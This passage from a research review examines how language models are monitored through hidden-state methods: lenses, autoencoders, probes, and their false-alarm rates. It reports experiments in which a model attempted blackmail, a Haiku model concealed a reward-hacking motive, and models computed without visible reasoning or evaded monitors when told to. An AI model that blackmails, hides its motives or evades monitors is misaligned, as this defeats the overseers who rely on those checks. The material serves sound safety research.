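Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to Sonnet 4.5 in a similar scenario. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then removed the J-lens vectors for these and related tokens, such as "scenario" and "testing", and ran the model 180 times on six versions of the scenario. The model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%), up from none.

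Removing the vector for "scenario" makes the model less likely to write that word, which partly explains the first change. The second change is more important because none of the removed words relates to blackmail. However, the experiment compared the altered model only with the unaltered one. Removing the same number of unrelated words would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model in general. The model still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend on suspicion alone.

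### Does the description come from the hidden state?

A description of a hidden state can be accurate and still reveal nothing new about the model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its input. A description may lack privileged information because it repeats the input text, which the hidden states largely preserve, or because the describing model adds its own knowledge. For example, if a hidden state represents the words "United States" and the description mentions the dollar, the dollar could have come from either model.

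To test existing methods, they used factual questions from earlier evaluations of those methods. The questions covered six relations, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Two methods, Patchscopes and LIT, answered from hidden states. LIT is a forerunner of Activation Oracles that receives the states of all the tokens. The same language model also answered from the text alone. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

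| Source of the answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Hidden states, Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method did better on average than reading the text. This shows only that these questions can't separate the target model's knowledge from the describing model's own, so LIT may still have used the target model's knowledge.

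In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states, and had another model answer from the reconstruction. This mostly matched LIT when the reconstruction used the states of all tokens. When it used a single token's state, it did about as well as Patchscopes on half of the relations and worse on the others. In a third experiment, they asked about facts where the knowledge of the describing model and the model being described could differ, and the descriptions often reflected what the describing model knew. Such descriptions could lead readers to think a model knows things it doesn't.

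This is a stronger form of the surface-baseline objection to probes. Like a linear probe, a language model can exploit information from the text, but it can also add facts of its own, which a linear probe can't do.

NLAs only partly answer the objection. The verbalizer receives one hidden state, not the text, and its description is too short to reproduce its long training passages, although it sometimes quotes from them. But it starts as a copy of the target model, so it shares that model's knowledge and can make the same inferences. It might turn a hidden state that represents "chemistry question with four options" into a remark about a benchmark, even if the target model never made that connection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than the hidden state contains. Giving another model the same transcripts and asking it which ones the target would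 suspect are tests would be a direct control for the figures on test awareness.

The language-switching case is better evidence. The researchers examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. Someone reading the English prompt would have little reason to expect a reply in Russian or Korean. But five transcripts is a small sample, and the researchers chose them because a switch had occurred. They would also need descriptions of similar conversations without a switch to know how often the method wrongly indicates one.

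Only the first half of the objection applies to the Jacobian lens, because the lens has no describing model. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told models to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared in the lens, but it appeared almost as often when the prompt merely mentioned it. The silent steps are more convincing, because neither 21 nor "spider" was in the prompt, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer as the words' meanings would predict.

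Researchers also tested both methods on a model with a hidden motive that its prompts didn't reveal. Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent with an NLA identified the motive in 12–15% of its investigations without access to the training data. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3%.

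That is useful for an auditor, but the verbalizer was a copy of the altered model, so its own weights also contained the secret. The motive in its output may have come from those weights instead of the hidden states. An NLA trained on a later layer presumably started from the same weights, but its output didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the hidden states contributed something. A sharper test would be to run the successful verbalizer on hidden states from an unaltered Haiku 3.5. If the output still described flaws in reward models, the verbalizer would be the source.

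With the Jacobian lens, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens as the altered model began to reply, even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a model without the secret training, and the logit lens didn't show them in the altered one. Here the information must have come from the model under study. But the researchers already knew which two words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick them out of a list of mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

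## What do the readings explain while the model is generating?

Someone who monitors a model has to interpret readings as the text appears, while an auditor can spend days on a few hidden states. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program so that it passes some tests, and a probe gives a 90% chance that the agent will rewrite the tests instead. The operator can use this prediction to stop the agent in time. If the probability jumped right after the third failed repair, the reading may also show when something changed. It might point to a cause, meaning a pattern in the hidden states without which the agent would leave the tests alone. With a different method, the operator might also get an explanation that a person can follow, such as "no repair will pass these tests, so change them". A method that provides a prediction, a time, a cause or an explanation often can't provide the other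 three.

### Which methods provide what?

Predictions are the easiest to check, because the operator only has to wait. They are also enough for some purposes, such as stopping a model early once its answer is readable.

It is harder to tell when a change happened. A probe's score may rise late because the probe is weak, or early because it responds to the type of question. Forced answers give a separate estimate of when an answer becomes stable. For a behaviour such as rewriting tests, the operator can have the model continue several times from each of several successive points and record how often the behaviour occurs, as Subhnil and colleagues did with wrong answers. Both methods need many extra runs, so they suit later investigation better than live monitoring.

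To find a cause, the operator has to intervene, for example by copying the run at the moment of the alarm and removing the probe's direction from the hidden states in one copy. Suppose the agent rewrites the tests in 18 of 20 unaltered continuations, 17 of 20 with a random direction removed, and 4 of 20 with the probe's direction removed. Then the pattern the probe detects contributes to the behaviour, at least in this run.

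| Method | Prediction | Date | Cause | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | Yes, for the property it was trained on | Roughly, if another method agrees | No | Only the name of the property |
| Forced answers and repeated continuations | Yes | Yes, for an answer or outcome | Only for the text, not the hidden states | No |
| Distances between hidden states | Sometimes, for correctness | Not so far | No | No |
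| Steering and patching | No | No | Yes, under the conditions tested | No |
| Descriptions in words and the Jacobian lens | Sometimes | Roughly | Only with an added intervention | Yes, but it may be wrong or incomplete |

### When the text has little effect on the answer

Readings can add most where the written reasoning is a poor guide to what the model will do. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* looked for such cases by putting mistakes into a model's reasoning. The main experiments used Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT and questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The procedure was as follows:

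1. Let the model answer a question in writing, and keep the response only if the answer is correct and the reasoning has at least three steps.
2. Alter one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. For GSM8K, the researchers changed a number or an operation. For the other two sets, they inserted a misleading statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.
3. Delete everything after the altered step and make the model continue from there.
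4. Sort the continuations into three outcomes, using Claude Haiku for the cases that simple rules can't settle.

In one example, a person has 5 apples and buys 3 more, but in the altered step she buys 7 and ends up with 12. The outcome is silent bypass if the model then answers 8 without comment, self-correction if it points out that she bought 3, and error propagation if it answers 12.

| Result | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
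|---|---|---|---|
| Error propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Self-correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Silent bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Accuracy without any alteration | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |

Mistakes spread more often on the sets that were harder for the model, and when they came earlier. A mistake a quarter of the way through the reasoning spread 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for one three quarters of the way through. On easy problems, the written steps had so little effect on the answer that the paper calls them decorative. The model didn't necessarily have a hidden plan, because the question was still in the prompt and the model could have read the 3 there and redone the sum.

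In the paper's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of alteration for only 0.8%. But the type made a large difference on at least one task, BBH's multi-step arithmetic problems, where altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time and misleading statements did so only 18.6% of the time. Results also varied by model. On BBH as a whole, Llama-3.1-8B followed the mistake in 65.5% of cases, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 did so in 16.8%.

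The researchers then tested whether Gemma's hidden states around the altered step could predict the outcome. The best classifier distinguished the three outcomes with 75.3% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for always guessing the most common one. Another classifier predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether the error would propagate.

These scores are only as reliable as the labels. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed every time on whether an error had propagated, and the paper's labels matched theirs in 96% of cases. Bypass was much harder to distinguish from self-correction. Among continuations without error propagation, Claude Haiku labelled between 4% and 89% as bypass, depending on how its instructions were worded.

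An earlier set of labels relied on keywords such as "wait", which also appeared in some of the inserted statements. The three-way classifier was 99.9% accurate with those labels, but its accuracy fell to 75.0% when the researchers corrected them and left the hidden states unchanged. The classifier had evidently learned to recognise types of alteration.

A classifier could also do well by recognising which dataset a question came from, since nearly all GSM8K continuations ended in bypass. In a small check against human labels, a probe for bypass beat a constant guess by 21 percentage points on MMLU, tied with it on GSM8K, and did six points worse on BBH.

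Steering gave little evidence that what the probe reads causes the outcome. Adding the probe's direction for error propagation changed no more outcomes than adding random directions did. When the researchers steered with eight directions at once, at the highest strength, the outcome changed in 14 of 57 cases of error propagation.

Someone who monitors only the text will flag harmless mistakes on easy problems, and on hard problems has to catch consequential mistakes before the model builds on them. A good probe could help with both by indicating which mistakes the model is about to build on, but these probes do that only moderately well.

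### Computation that leaves no text

Some computation never appears in the text. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made 13 models answer artificial problems immediately, with or without a string of irrelevant tokens before the answer. The string was the same for every question, so it couldn't contain reasoning about any particular one. Many of the models were still more accurate with it, by up to 13 percentage points, excluding one larger gain that selection effects may have inflated. Some models gained nothing, and the benefit depended on the task and the tokens used.

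In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 was told to withhold the product of two numbers if it was odd. The irrelevant tokens raised its success rate on odd products from 33.5% to 44.5% without making its other answers less accurate. The text before the answer didn't show the model working out whether the product was odd. Baherwani and colleagues present this as a capability in artificial tasks and don't claim that models use it to evade monitors in realistic settings.

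The hidden states contained some information that the text lacked. The researchers trained linear probes on Qwen3-235B's hidden states at the irrelevant tokens they had added. With one helpful type of token, the probes predicted the correct answer better than they did without the added tokens. A monitor that reads hidden states might therefore detect computation that a text monitor would miss, but the model may not use everything the probes can read. In one setting, the added tokens still helped when the researchers blocked them from using information from the question, so at least some of the benefit must come from something other than work on the problem.

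Other models are built to reason without text. CODI, like COCONUT, reasons in vectors instead of words. During training, it learns to match the hidden states of a version that writes out its steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a tiny three-layer version, with six reasoning vectors, on a task with known intermediate values:

s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

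Here "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 4, 9 and 6, the model computes 4 × 9 + 1 = 37 and then 37 × 6 + 1 = 223. Dividing 223 by 50 leaves a remainder of 23, which is the answer.

On problems of this length, the intermediate value, 37 in this example, was readable with the logit lens throughout the six vectors. To test whether the model used this value, Liang and Pan changed the second input and then restored individual hidden states from the original run. Restoring the state at the marker just before the six vectors brought back the correct answer every time. Restoring one of the later vectors never did, although the value was readable there too.

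With three updates instead of two, both intermediate values were readable. With four or more, usually only the last one or two were. The readings therefore gave only part of the calculation, even in a task where the researchers knew every value to look for.

According to the researchers, the model doesn't always need the earlier values. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so many different earlier values lead to the same result. When the researchers replaced 50 with a prime number, multiplying by anything except zero kept all the values distinct, so the model had to preserve more information. Accuracy fell, and the intermediate values became harder to read or disappeared.

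### One reading or its whole course?

If a model's reasoning develops over time, a series of readings might contain more information than a single one. For example, two responses could both end with a 60% probability of harm, even if the probability rose steadily from 10% in one and swung between 20% and 90% in the other. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using the hidden states of the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final response would be harmful.

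Readings from one token at a time were too erratic to follow, with an average jump of 0.26 in probability from each token to the next. The researchers therefore used a running maximum. Their probe first converts each hidden state into a shorter vector z, then keeps the highest value so far in each position of that vector:

z̄_t = max(z_1, z_2, …, z_t)

If one position has the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 at successive tokens, the running maximum is 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The probe turns z̄_t into a probability of harm, which can still fall because higher values at some positions lower it. A second classifier then uses features of the whole probability curve, such as its slope, variability and final level.

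On one set of prompts, probes that took the running maximum over the whole text averaged an AUROC of 0.925, much higher than the 0.720 for probes that read the last token. Three language models that read the written reasoning scored between 0.66 and 0.88. But the researchers describe giving these models only the reasoning, while the probes also had access to the prompt and to training examples, so the results don't measure how much the hidden states add to the prompt, the written reasoning and the examples.

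Following the readings over time added little unless the single reading was poor. The researchers tried 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the single reading had an AUROC below 0.70, the second classifier raised it by 0.217 on average.

Some of those gains overstate how much new information the readings add. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on one dataset, AUROC rose from 0.307 to 0.802. But 0.307 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so reversing the original ranking would have given 0.693 without any new information. Reversal can't explain the 31-billion-parameter version's rise from 0.462 to 0.835, because it would have given only 0.538.

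A monitor matters most when the reasoning looks safe but the response is harmful, or the reverse. On these mismatches, the single reading and the second classifier each caught about 40% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The second classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but the groups were too small for the difference to be significant. So the evidence that tracking a probe's readings over time helps is weakest when the reasoning text is misleading.

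The same approach gave smaller gains for mathematical errors. AUROC rose by an average of 0.063 when the researchers tested it on types of problem left out of training. For the five Qwen and Llama models, there was no gain when the researchers trained it on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on another. It predicted errors nearly as well after 5% of the reasoning as after all of it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues think unstable reasoning becomes visible almost at once. The classifier may instead have been recognising difficult questions, especially since it also used readings from the prompt.

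The level at which the readings settled helped most in predicting harmful responses, while how much they fluctuated helped most in predicting mathematical errors. But a fluctuating curve doesn't show which step went wrong or why.

### What developers monitor now

The UK's AI Security Institute uses the term "monitorability" for how well people can tell what an AI system is doing. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops, and the main concern is written reasoning.

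In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team expects text to become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The update cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and also refers to OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra.

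OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI says this is because Astra needs fewer written steps and has more control over what it writes on simpler tasks. On complex tasks, Astra still seems to have trouble concealing the necessary reasoning. OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and reports that it is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The tests measure Astra's ability to evade monitoring when told to, not how often it hides its reasoning in normal use.

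Anthropic's team has responded by shifting its focus from its long-term goal of a complete account of how models work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate hidden states into text. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Published tests of natural language autoencoders support that caution, since the autoencoders' descriptions often contained false details and sometimes missed suspicions that the model had openly written.

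Companies also use probes to look for particular kinds of misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that can detect reward hacking as it happens. A model is reward hacking when it exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be valuable. An internal signal that accompanies cheating is enough to flag possible cheating, but it doesn't show that the model knows it is cheating.

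### Rare events and false alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a model takes a million steps, of which 100 are bad. A detector catches 90% of the bad steps and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- correct alarms: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- share of alarms that are correct: 90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer would have to check about 112 alarms to find each bad step, and the detector would still miss ten bad steps. If half of the million steps were bad, almost 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it compares bad cases with good ones regardless of how common each is. Researchers often test probes on sets with many bad cases, which can make the probes seem much closer to practical use than they are.

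The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be correct. Adding a second detector is more realistic. If it is equally accurate and checks only the 10,089 flagged steps, it keeps 81 of the 90 correct alarms and about 100 of the false ones, so nearly 45% of the remaining alarms are correct. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Two probes on the same hidden states might both react to the same misleading words, so a different kind of detector would probably help more.

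The probes in published tests would do worse in this example. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe would raise more than 10,000 alarms and catch only about 43 of the 100 bad steps. A probe with the detection and false-alarm rates that Chrabąszcz and colleagues report for mismatches between reasoning and response would raise 40 correct alarms and almost 50,000 false ones.

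Detectors that don't read hidden states directly also produce many false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If 100 conversations in a million were harmful, a 78% detection rate would produce 78 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Some of the apparent false alarms could be cases that the stronger classifier missed. Each assessment includes a priority score, so reviewers can begin with the most serious cases.

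Zhang and colleagues describe self-assessment as one layer among several, and this is a sensible role for readings of hidden states too. A reading too unreliable to justify blocking a response can still be used to choose which responses get a closer check that takes more resources.

### Access, cost and new models

Outsiders can rarely use these methods on the most capable models, because the developers don't release the weights. Baherwani and colleagues used the companies' online services to measure how irrelevant tokens affected Claude and GPT models, but they had to study the mechanism in Qwen3-235B, whose weights are public. Without access to the hidden states, a regulator or customer would have to trust the developer's own monitoring.

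Running a linear probe takes very little computation. A model with 70 billion parameters and hidden states of 8,192 numbers does roughly 70 billion multiplications per token, while the probe does 8,192. Storage can be a bigger problem. At two bytes per number, the hidden states from all 80 layers take up about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for a response of 10,000 tokens. A live monitor would therefore normally read the states from a few layers and then discard them.

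Describing hidden states in words takes far more compute. With a natural language autoencoder, describing 50 hidden states from a response could take 25,000 tokens. A developer would also have to train a new autoencoder for each model, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build theirs from copies of the model being studied. Self-assessment takes much less compute because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more tokens.

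Developers also have to retrain probes when the model changes, since another model may represent the same property along a different direction. Collecting examples can take more work than training the probe. Chrabąszcz and colleagues reduced this work by using a template to ask the model whether existing labelled texts were harmful. For Qwen3-14B, probes trained on these prompts reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on the model's own responses. The developer still has to run the new model on the examples, but doesn't have to generate and label thousands of responses.

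In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to detect harmful text without any labelled examples. They selected individual neurons in open-weight models by examining which texts activated each neuron and how it affected the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

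A new probe also needs new tests, because a threshold that gave few false alarms on one model may give many on another. Using a probe's score as a training signal is risky, since a model might learn to avoid detection without changing its behaviour.
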